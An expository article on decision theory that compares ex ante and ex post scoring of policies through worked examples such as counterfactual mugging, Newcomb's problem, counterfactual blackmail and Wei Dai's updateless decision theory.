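# Evaluating AI policies over counterfactual histories the agent will never reach

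## Histories, policies and the two moments at which a policy can be scored

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. When choices come in several stages, the agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every sequence of events it might meet. Only one of those sequences will happen, so most of any policy covers situations that never arise. A chess player who prepares a reply to each of twenty opening moves will use only one of them in a game. Decision theorists disagree about whether the unused instructions should count when judging a policy. The disagreement matters in practice because in some problems counting them changes what the agent ought to do now.

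### The tree of possible histories

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a standard formal model. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. A history is a finite or infinite sequence of these actions and observations, and a policy is a function that takes each finite history to the agent's next action. The possible histories form a tree. Each node is a history, and each further action or observation leads to a longer one. The part of the tree that follows a given history is a branch, and a branch is unreached if the agent is not in it and will not enter it.

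Two more ingredients turn the tree into a decision problem. The prior is the probability distribution that the agent holds, before it has observed anything, over how the environment will behave. The utility function gives a number to each complete history, higher for better ones. (Everitt and colleagues give a number to each observation and add them up over the agent's lifetime, which also yields one total per history.)

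In a small example, an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then buys or declines a ticket. Buying brings a net gain of $10 after heads and a net loss of $6 after tails, while declining brings no gain or loss. The tree has four complete histories. There are also four deterministic policies: always buy, buy only after heads, buy only after tails, and never buy.

The ex ante score of a policy is its expected utility, computed from the prior before any observation:

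ex ante score of π = Σ P(h | π) · u(h)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over all complete histories h, P(h | π) is the prior probability of h if the agent follows π, and u(h) is the utility of h. If utility is measured in dollars, always buying scores 2, buying only after heads scores 5, buying only after tails scores −3, and never buying scores 0.

The ex post score is the expected utility of continuing with the policy once the agent has observed something and updated on it. If g is the history so far, then

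ex post score of π after g = Σ P(h | g, π) · u(h)

Updating on g sets the probability of every history that does not begin with g to zero and scales up the rest. After tails, policies that buy score −6 and policies that decline score 0, regardless of what they prescribe after heads. The choice of score makes no difference in this example, because the policy with the best ex ante score buys after heads and declines after tails, as does an agent that waits for the coin and then maximises the ex post score.

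"Before any observation" needs careful definition when someone else is forecasting the agent's behaviour. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. If we ask at any time after the birth which plan would *cause* the best results, the forecast is already fixed and no plan can alter it. The paper's definition avoids this problem by conditioning on the policy. For each policy, we work out how the predictor would behave towards an agent with that policy, then the probability of each history, and then the average utility. The ex ante scores below follow that definition.

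### Counterfactual mugging

The two scores differ in a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people accurately and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that on heads it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent will never meet Omega again.

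Before the toss, a policy of paying has a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of winning $10,000, so its ex ante score is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. A policy of refusing scores 0 because it gains and loses nothing whichever way the coin lands. After tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0.

| Policy | Ex ante score | Ex post score after tails | Ex post score after heads |
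|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 4,950 | −100 | 10,000 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows how this problem differs from the ticket example. After heads the agent has no choice to make, yet its income there depends on an instruction for tails. In the ticket example, the payoff in each history did not depend on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, draws the same distinction between problems where the payoff depends only on behaviour under the inputs the agent actually received and problems where it depends on behaviour under any input. Environments of the second kind are policy-dependent. They break the usual assumption in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) that the environment is "fixed independently of the agent's policy" (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement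 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

Nesov rules out two easy reasons for the agent to pay after tails. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. Such a contract would have made paying cheaper than refusing. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent cannot justify paying by supposing that another version of itself really collects the $10,000. Omega is therefore asking the agent to pay $100 for a benefit that the agent knows it will not receive.

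According to the encyclopedia entry on the problem at LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, people generally agree that an agent able to commit itself before the coin toss should do so. The dispute is about what an agent should do if it made no commitment and has already seen the coin land tails.

### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

The vocabulary for most of the debate comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

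Under evidential decision theory, the agent picks the action that would be "the best *news* to learn one has performed" (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). In Newcomb's problem that action is one-boxing, because an agent that learns it has one-boxed also learns that the million is probably there.

Under causal decision theory, the agent picks the action with the best expected causal consequences, treating its choice as an intervention that leaves the past unchanged. In Newcomb's problem that action is two-boxing, because the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

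In Everitt and colleagues' account, the evidential and causal agents differ in only one term. Let s be the hidden state of the world, here a full or empty box, and a the action. The evidential agent weighs outcomes by P(s | a), the probability of the state given the action, while the causal agent uses P(s). If the causal agent thinks full and empty are equally likely, it values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. It values two-boxing $1,000 more whatever probabilities it starts with. Philosophers have not settled on an answer. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of the 931 responses favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

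The ex ante score favours one-boxing even when the predictor is far from perfect. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One-boxing then scores 0.75 × 1,000,000 = 750,000, and two-boxing scores 0.25 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 251,000. This matters for whether such problems occur outside philosophy, and Everitt and colleagues think they do. Their examples are employers who judge whether a candidate is trustworthy and predictors who can read an artificial agent's source code.

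Evidential decision theory and the ex ante score favor the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in counterfactual mugging. According to the LessWrong entry, an agent following either evidential or causal decision theory refuses to pay in the mugging. The causal agent refuses because paying causes only a loss. The evidential agent refuses because it has already updated on tails, and given tails, paying is evidence only that it will be $100 poorer. Counterfactual mugging therefore separates the question of updating from the older dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

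### Why a branch goes unreached

A branch can be unreached for quite different reasons, and an argument for counting one sort of branch may have no force for another.

An observation often rules out a history that still counts toward a policy's score. The heads branch of the counterfactual mugging is one example. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure but no fantastic benefactor. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. A policy of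 never showing the card keeps Bob at p = 0.5 and costs her 25 cents every time. Once Alice sees that her card is low, she knows the high-card history won't happen, yet her loss in that history is her only reason to keep the low card hidden.

In other problems, the agent's own policy keeps it from reaching the branch. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. An evidential agent declines to look because it foresees that it would take both boxes once it knew the contents, and a policy of doing that is evidence that the opaque box is empty. The agent thus avoids the histories in which it looks because of what it expects it would do in them.

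Some branches exist only in another agent's prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a "counterfactual blackmail" problem in which a researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program wires over $100 million within a day. The cautious researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program would pay. A program with a policy of refusing never sees the virus, because the researcher predicts how it would respond and gives up the plan. Unlike the agent that declined to look in the box, the program took no earlier step to avoid this branch.

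"Unreached" describes a branch from outside the problem, and an agent cannot always tell from the inside whether it is on one. If a predictor forecasts by running a detailed simulation, the simulated agent sees just what the real one would see. Cooper and colleagues apply this to Newcomb's problem, with an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated agent or the real one. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulated agent, whose choice determines whether the box is filled, and loses $1,000 if it is the real one. Even counting only what the choice causes, one-boxing is therefore worth $499,500 more on average.

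Finally, a branch can be logically impossible. The LessWrong entry describes a version of the mugging that replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, which the agent does not know. An odd digit counts as heads and an even digit as tails. Arithmetic fixes the digit, so one branch contains a contradiction, and the agent is uncertain only because it has not calculated the digit.

### What a score for an unreached branch requires

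Scoring behaviour in a branch requires a model of what would happen there. For a coin flip, the prior provides it. For branches that begin with an act the agent is sure it will not perform, the ordinary method of conditioning on the act fails. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an action A has probability zero, then the probability of any outcome B given A is 0/0, which is undefined. Everitt and colleagues respond by requiring that the agent's model give every action some positive probability, but this does not guarantee a sensible score. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best available action only if cosmic rays had scrambled its circuits. Given that it takes the action, it must be damaged, so the action looks bad for a reason unrelated to its consequences.

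Scoring a policy also requires a utility for the outcomes on the branch. The figure of 4,950 comes from treating dollars as utility, but with a fair coin, paying has a positive ex ante score whenever the agent values the prize on heads more than the $100 it gives up on tails. The calculation assumes that the agent still gives the prize full weight after seeing tails. An agent that refuses to pay can reject this assumption without disputing the arithmetic.

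The last requirement is a definite account of what the agent would do on the branch and how others would respond. If the agent randomises, its policy alone does not settle this. Suppose it would pay Omega with probability q. If Omega draws one simulated choice from the policy and rewards a payment, the ex ante score is 0.5 × 10,000q − 0.5 × 100q = 4,950q, which rises with q. If Omega rewards only agents that are certain to pay, any q below 1 scores −50q, so an agent that pays only some of the time does worse than one that always refuses.

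An agent's behaviour on a branch can also matter as evidence, even without a predictor. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. One version of evidential decision theory treats only the next action as evidence. An agent using it pays the doctor, because it gets no evidence from how it would treat a kitten until it meets one. A second version treats the whole future policy as evidence. An agent using this version sees from the start that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is probably free of the parasite, and does not pay the doctor, whether or not it ever meets a kitten.

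## When behaviour on an unreached branch changes a policy's score

Once the coin in the ticket example has landed tails, the agent can forget about heads and still follow the best policy. In counterfactual mugging, forgetting about heads lowers its ex ante score from 4,950 to 0. This is because the ex ante score splits into independent pieces, one for each branch, in the ticket example but not in counterfactual mugging.

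### The separable case

Suppose an agent has a single prior, a perfect memory and an unchanging utility function, and its environment responds only to the actions it takes. Write a complete history z as a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on, with a for actions and o for observations. The probability of z under a policy π is then a product of two groups of factors:

P(z | π) = [π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · …] × [e(o₁ | a₁) · e(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …]

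The first group holds the probabilities with which the policy picks each action. The second holds the probabilities that the agent's prior gives to each observation, given everything before it, and the policy does not appear there. Textbook models often assume this outright. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026), for example, factors the joint probability of states, observations and actions into an environment part and a policy part, and assumes that the agent cannot modify the environment. Everitt and colleagues call such models dualistic and consider them accurate for a program playing chess, where the environment has no information about the program except its moves.

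Now pick a history h and cut the policy in two. Let c, the continuation, be the instructions for h and everything after it, and let r be the rest of the policy. Some complete histories pass through h and the others miss it, so the sum that defines the ex ante score has two parts:

ex ante score of (r, c) = A(r) + P(h | r) · W(c)

A(r) is the sum of the utilities of the histories that miss h, each weighted by its probability. In those histories the agent never uses an instruction from c and the environment does not react to c, so A depends on r alone. P(h | r) is the probability of reaching h, which depends on the instructions along the way. W(c) is the ex post score of the continuation after h.

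If we replace c with another continuation c′ and leave r alone, A cancels and the ex ante score changes by

P(h | r) · [W(c′) − W(c)]

If P(h | r) is positive, this has the same sign as the change in the ex post score. So any continuation that is best after h was also best at the start, whatever the policy prescribes elsewhere.

In the ticket example, with tails as h, A is 5 if the agent buys after heads and 0 if it declines. In both cases, declining after tails instead of buying adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the score.

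Economists often state the same property as an axiom. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), an agent that has learned of an event E prefers plan f to plan g exactly when, at the start, it preferred "f if E happens, g otherwise" to g. Those last two plans are identical outside E, so nothing outside E can affect the comparison. Soares and Fallenstein argue for scoring whole policies, but accept that the separable case is the common one, writing that conditioning on what one has observed "is usually the best policy".

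### Where the split can fail

The condition that P(h | r) be positive matters because if it is zero, the second term vanishes and every continuation after h gets the same ex ante score. Suppose a buyer could also tear up the ticket. A policy of never buying scores 0 whether it prescribes keeping a ticket or tearing it up, because the agent never has one. *Inertial Updating* (2023) describes this lack of guidance on events of probability zero as a major drawback of the standard model. An agent needs some further rule to get sensible instructions for such histories.

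Memory matters because the derivation changes c while holding r fixed. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines perfect recall to mean that the set of states an agent considers possible can shrink as a history goes on but never grow back. The driver in the standard absent-minded driver puzzle lacks perfect recall. In the version in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the driver succeeds only by passing the first exit and taking the second, but cannot remember at an exit whether it is the first, so the same instruction has to serve for both. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the probability of success is x(1 − x), which peaks at 1/4 when x = 1/2. A driver with a memory would continue at the first exit, leave at the second, and always succeed. Without memory, the instruction for the second exit also affects the chance of reaching it,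 even though no one is predicting the driver.

Using a single prior also matters. If an agent instead judges each policy by the worst distribution in a set, changing the policy's behaviour on one branch may change which distribution is worst. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this failure.

The environment's indifference to the policy is the assumption that fails in counterfactual mugging. In a policy-dependent environment, each factor e(o | past) becomes e(o | past, π), and the split turns into

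ex ante score of (r, c) = A(r, c) + P(h | r, c) · W(r, c)

The continuation now appears in all three places. It may change the payoffs on other branches, the chance of reaching h, or the value of actions elsewhere in the policy. Comparing continuations only by their value after h can miss any of these effects.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, built this dependence into the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In their version, the rewards and the chances of moving between states depend on the agent's policy as well as on its current state and action. They give Newcomb's problem small payoffs, 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability x if the agent's policy is to one-box with probability x. One-boxing then brings 10x on average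 and two-boxing brings 10x + 5. The score of the policy is

x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

For any given policy, a draw of "two-box" is worth 5 more than a draw of "one-box". But the policy's score rises from 5 to 10 as x, the probability of drawing "one-box", goes from 0 to 1, because the box is also filled more often as x rises.

Bell and colleagues give the example of a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, while other drivers do not know which kind of day it is. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving seems better. But if many such cars drive carefully every day, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Trips become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial could not measure the effect of changing the policy because it compared two actions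 under a single policy, a daily random choice. Bell and colleagues think most real problems are only partly like this, since most of what surrounds a car responds only to what the car does.

### How accurate Omega has to be

Omega never errs in the original counterfactual mugging. Suppose instead that it predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent would pay or refuse. Assume also that the coin is fair and independent of the prediction, that Omega asks for the $100 whenever the coin lands tails, that the agent's policy is either to pay for certain or to refuse for certain, and that a dollar is always worth the same to it. Then

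ex ante score of paying = 0.5 × 10,000q − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000q − 50

ex ante score of refusing = 0.5 × 10,000(1 − q) = 5,000 − 5,000q

Refusing now has a positive score because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Paying scores higher when 10,000q > 5,050, or q > 0.505.

| Accuracy q | Pay on tails | Refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| 0.505 | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| 0.6 | 2,950 | 2,000 |
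| 1 | 4,950 | 0 |

When h is tails, P(h) is 0.5 under both policies, and the ex post scores are −100 for a payer and 0 for a refuser at every level of accuracy. The instruction for tails also affects A, which is 5,000q for a payer and 5,000(1 − q) for a refuser.

The required accuracy is only 50.5% because the prize is a hundred times the payment. With a prize B and a payment C, the threshold is 1/2 + C/(2B), so a prize of $200 with the same payment would require 75%. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that a predictor need not be much better than random if the stakes are high enough.

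Accuracy is a slightly misleading measure, though, when Omega recognises one sort of agent better than the other. Agents have a reason to pay only if the rate at which Omega predicts payment is more than one percentage point higher for payers than for refusers. If Omega predicts payment for everybody, it is right about every payer but gives nobody a reason to pay. Agents do have a reason to pay when it predicts payment for 60% of payers and 58% of refusers, even though it is wrong about most refusers.

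The coin's bias matters as well. If heads has probability k, paying scores higher when

k(2q − 1) × 10,000 > (1 − k) × 100

With a 1% chance of heads, Omega has to be right more than 99.5% of the time for paying to be worthwhile. If the chance of heads is below 1 in 101, paying isn't worthwhile even if Omega is a perfect predictor. The probabilities of the branches therefore help determine what the agent should do on one of them. In the separable case, the probability of h only scaled the difference between two continuations and could not reverse it. Bell and colleagues note a related effect in their model, where the best policy can depend on how likely each starting state is, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process.

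The calculation also assumes that nobody else responds to the same instruction. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability n and Omega otherwise, and both predict perfectly. Paying Omega then scores 4,950(1 − n) and refusing scores 10,000n, so paying is better only if n is below about 0.33. Calculating the ex ante score therefore requires a prior over everyone who might reward or punish the instruction, including those the agent never meets.

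### Alice's card

In Demski and Garrabrant's card game, Bob states a probability p that the card is high. He loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes.

Suppose Alice never reveals a high card and reveals a low one with probability s. Bob knows her policy, so when she hides her card he puts the probability that it is high at

p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − s)) = 1/(2 − s)

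She hides her card with probability (2 − s)/2 and loses p² dollars each time she does, so her average loss is 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars. If she reveals half of her low cards, she loses an average of 33 cents, compared with 25 cents if she reveals none and 50 cents if she reveals all of them.

The ex post calculation instead supports showing a low card. If Alice has a low card and Bob expects her to hide it, he will say 0.5 unless she shows it, so showing it saves her 25 cents. The calculation leaves out the extra 75 cents she loses whenever she has a high card if her policy is to show low ones.

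To check that Bob's knowledge of Alice's policy causes the disagreement, we can replace him with a careless player who says 0.5 whenever he doesn't see a card. If Alice shows low cards and hides high ones, she now loses nothing with a low card and 25 cents with a high one, an average of 12.5 cents. Hiding every card still costs her 25 cents. Showing a low card is now better on both scores, because it no longer affects how much she loses with a high one.

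No cleverer scheme of partial disclosure helps Alice against the original Bob. His probability p may go up or down depending on what he sees, but it averages 0.5 before the deal. The average of p² is therefore 0.25 plus the variance of p. Anything Alice tells Bob about her card adds variance and so costs her money.

Bob's problem is separable. Economists study games like this as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender (here Alice) chooses what to disclose to a receiver (Bob). As *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) explains, a receiver who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule can plan a response to every message in advance or decide after seeing the message, with the same result. The theory also assumes that the sender can commit to a disclosure policy. Alice cannot do this in Demski and Garrabrant's game, where she plays once and decides after seeing her card.

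### Blackmail that never happens

In counterfactual blackmail, the policy changes the probability of reaching the branch. Let h be the arrival of the virus, and measure payoffs in millions of dollars. After h, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth −150 or less, so paying has the higher ex post score. But with a perfect predictor, P(h) is 1 for a program that would pay and 0 for one that would refuse, so their ex ante scores are −100 and 0. The payoff without the virus is the same for both programs.

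The predictor need not be perfect here either. Suppose the researcher releases the virus with probability v against a program that would pay and with probability w against one that would refuse, and that refusing costs exactly 150. The ex ante scores are −100v for paying and −150w for refusing, so refusing is better when w is less than two thirds of v. If the researcher releases the virus whenever a predictor with accuracy q predicts that the program would pay, then v = q and w = 1 − q, and refusing is better when q exceeds 0.6. At 90% accuracy, paying scores −90 and refusing scores −15.

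If a virus strikes programs regardless of how they would respond, v equals w, and paying is the better policy as well as the better action after the attack. The case for refusing therefore depends on the attacker choosing victims according to whether they would pay. The researcher in Soares and Fallenstein has good reason to do so, because a refusal costs the researcher $150 million too. If a successful threat brings in $100 million, even a risk-neutral researcher would need to be more than 60% confident of payment before making one.

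With a perfect predictor, calculating the ex post score of refusing requires conditioning on an event of probability zero, because the program's own policy guarantees that it will not receive the virus. The same paper's "evidential blackmail" problem avoids this difficulty. A trading program believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends a message requesting $100 million if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this rule but does not reveal which case holds.

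A program that would pay receives the message 99.6% of the time. Its expected score before any message arrives is −(0.996 × 100) − (0.004 × 150) = −100.2 million. A program that would refuse receives the message only if there is a scandal, so it scores −(0.004 × 150) = −0.6 million. Once the message arrives, conditioning on the policy reverses this ranking. Given that the program pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, but given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays. A causal agent refuses because paying cannot prevent the scandal, although it pays in counterfactual blackmail. Updating on an observation can thus mislead an evidential agent in this problem and a causal agent in counterfactual blackmail.

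### Changing tastes and ordinary contingency plans

People also abandon plans because their preferences change. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent with a sliding horizon, which always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose such an agent considers only today and tomorrow, and on Tuesday it can either take 1 unit of reward or wait until Wednesday for 3. On Monday it plans to take the 1, since Wednesday lies beyond its horizon. On Tuesday, Wednesday is within its horizon, so it decides to wait. Its plan changes because it applies a different utility function on Tuesday than it did on Monday, not because it has learned anything new or because anybody has predicted its behaviour.

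Everitt and colleagues remove this inconsistency by giving the agent a fixed lifetime, so that it counts the same rewards at every step. A fixed lifetime does not help in counterfactual mugging, where the agent already values money the same way before and after the coin toss.

Soares and Fallenstein describe another reversal without any change in preferences. A causal agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the change will carry over to the copy. Afterwards it would defect, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

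Ordinary contingency planning does not produce this kind of conflict. A household buys fire insurance while a fire is still possible, though one will probably never happen, so the ex post score at the moment of payment already includes the possibility of a fire. The insurer's promise also does not depend on what the household would do in a year without a fire. Omega's request is more like an insurer asking for the premium after a year with no fire, and explaining that it would have covered a fire only for customers who would pay such a bill.

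## Updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory, an agent pays such a bill if a policy of paying had the best ex ante score. Wei Dai set out the first version on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and revised it six months later. An agent that follows the theory never discards the histories that its observations have ruled out, because it never updates on those observations.

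### The agent as a subroutine

Dai describes the agent as a program S. Its input X is a string holding all the agent's memories and sensory data, and its output Y is the agent's decision. The world is a larger program that calls S at various points. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world that calls S with X receives Y. So does any part that runs a different program on X with the same outputs as S, such as a predictor's model of the agent.

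The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might all run. If what it wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, this reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run. When the agent receives an input X, it considers each possible output, estimates how the programs would run if its own program, S, returned that output for X, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to supply the estimates and left open how to build one.

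The agent never conditions on its input X, and uses it only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. Suppose a candidate program never calls S with X, and nothing in that program depends on what S would return for X. The program then contributes the same amount to expected utility whichever output the agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. A Bayesian would set the program's probability to zero and rescale the rest, but here the agent can ignore it.

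Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that gives the agent $100 to start with. (Heads and tails are reversed here from Dai's version.) After tails, the program calls S and deducts $100 if S pays. After heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return after tails and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay. With a perfect predictor, the agent ends up with $5,050 on average if S pays and $100 if S refuses, a difference of $4,950.

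Ordinary learning also follows from this rule. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The instructions with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls are to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn (5/10 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red), which is also the probability a Bayesian gets by updating.

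### Choosing the whole map

Under the 2009 rule, an agent chooses one output at a time. This causes a problem when identical agents with the same preferences receive different inputs and need to give different outputs. Dai published a fix in "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy" in February 2010, and the revised theory is usually called UDT 1.1.

In a version with a predictor, a coin decides whether the agent sees the number 1 or the number 2, and the agent then prints A or B. A perfect predictor pays it $10 if the letter differs from the one it would have printed on seeing the other number. The payment therefore depends on both of the policy's instructions, one for each number, although the agent reaches only the branch for the number it sees.

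| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |
| B | B | 0 |

Suppose the agent sees 1. To compare A with B, it needs a belief about what it would print on seeing 2. If it thinks both letters are equally likely, A and B are both worth $5, so it breaks the tie, say by alphabetical order, and prints A. But it would have reasoned the same way on seeing 2 and printed A then too, so it gets nothing. Assuming that the two outputs must match because one program produces both does not help, since both letters then look worthless.

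An agent using the 2009 rule could still succeed if it happened to believe, while choosing its output on 1, that it would print B on 2, and, while choosing its output on 2, that it would print A on 1. But those beliefs already contain the solution, and the rule doesn't explain how the agent would come to hold them.

Under UDT 1.1, the agent scores all four maps from numbers to letters before it looks at the number. Two maps tie at 10, and the agent uses alphabetical order to choose the one that prints A on 1 and B on 2. Because the agent now breaks the tie once, between whole maps, its outputs for 1 and 2 come from the same map.

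McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a map f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The sum is over the ways E that the world's programs might run. M(f, E) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of the result. The agent finds the map f* with the highest value and returns f*(X) when it receives X. Since the search doesn't use X, the agent can do it once and then look up its answers.

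Choosing each output separately can fail even when no policies are tied for best. Suppose the predictor pays $10 for outputting A on input 1 and B on input 2, $4 for the reverse, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects itself to follow the $4 policy would get nothing if it changed only one output, so it has to change both at once to do better.

### Two ideas in one theory

Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in Dai's theory. One is policy selection, choosing a map from observations to actions instead of an action. David Gauthier had argued for something similar in 1994. Soares and Fallenstein defend it by comparing what the two kinds of agent can do. An agent that selects policies can always select the one that acts as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always act on the best policy. By the ex ante score, then, the policy selector never does worse. (Whether the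 ex ante score is still the right standard after the coin has landed is what critics of paying dispute.)

A causal agent that adopts policy selection but keeps the rest of its theory will refuse in counterfactual blackmail, but not in what Soares and Fallenstein call "retro blackmail". In this case, the researcher has stolen the agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to attack. The researcher predicts the agent by working out what the stolen code would do.

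The causal agent treats the stolen copy's behaviour as fixed. If the copy would end up refusing to pay, no attack will come, whatever the agent does to itself. If the copy would end up paying, the attack will come, and the agent would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. So it turns down a free patch that would make it refuse. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the patch. The researcher can work this out from the stolen code and therefore attacks.

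The other idea deals with this case by having the agent treat its decision as the output of an algorithm. A different decision then means a different output wherever that algorithm runs, including in the researcher's copy. If the agent accepts the patch, so does the copy, and no attack comes. Yudkowsky had built timeless decision theory on the same idea. His one-sentence summary, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), is that the agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

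Treating a policy as the output of an algorithm differs from treating it as evidence. In the parasite problem, an agent that scores policies by conditioning on them will leave kittens alone, because such a policy is evidence of health. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by a LessWrong user called AlephNeil, discusses the equivalent problem of a lesion that makes people smoke. AlephNeil argues that an updateless agent ignores the correlation and smokes, because a lesion could only affect the choice by writing part of the agent's program in advance, and the theory has the agent choose its program with no part already fixed. One reader generally agreed with the post but thought that this reframing "seems like cheating". The two ways of scoring a policy agree in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, where the correlation comes from someone predicting the agent, but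 they can differ when a hidden cause produces the correlation.

### If the algorithm had a different output

A deterministic algorithm has only one output for a given input. Asking what would happen if it gave a different output means reasoning from a false mathematical statement, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to do that. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts.

One approach uses a graph whose arrows stand for logical as well as causal dependence. The agent sets the node for its own algorithm to each policy in turn, follows the arrows, and keeps the policy with the best result. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, both moves depend on the same node, so the agent only compares the outcomes in which the moves match. The graph is hard to draw. Starting from a physical description of the world, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when written in a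 different programming language. It would also have to represent looser connections, such as an opponent who copies its move 80% of the time or has only a rough model of it.

The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each policy, it checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the outcome follows if its algorithm outputs that policy. It adopts the first policy that passes. In retro blackmail without the chance to self-modify, the best outcome is to lose nothing. Paying can't be proved to lead to that outcome, because the researcher attacks agents that would pay. The agent refuses because it can prove that refusing leads there, since the stolen copy would refuse too.

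No computer could carry out this search, since it requires knowing whether a proof exists at all. Soares and Fallenstein accept that because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. They are more worried about other faults. The method needs certainty about outcomes, so it fails in environments with chance events. It can also choose the wrong policy, because in logic a false statement implies every statement. Suppose a program always outputs Low, in a world where High, Medium and Low bring 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program does not output Medium. One can therefore also prove that if the program outputs Medium, the result is 3, so the search may select Medium as the best policy.

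The search is safe when it examines its own algorithm. If there were a proof in arithmetic that it would reject some policy, the search would find that this policy "leads to" the best outcome and adopt it, contradicting the proof. So no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. The search is not protected in this way when it examines simpler programs, like the one that always outputs Low. Replacing proofs with probabilities would allow for chance events, but it would bring back the problem of conditioning on something with probability zero.

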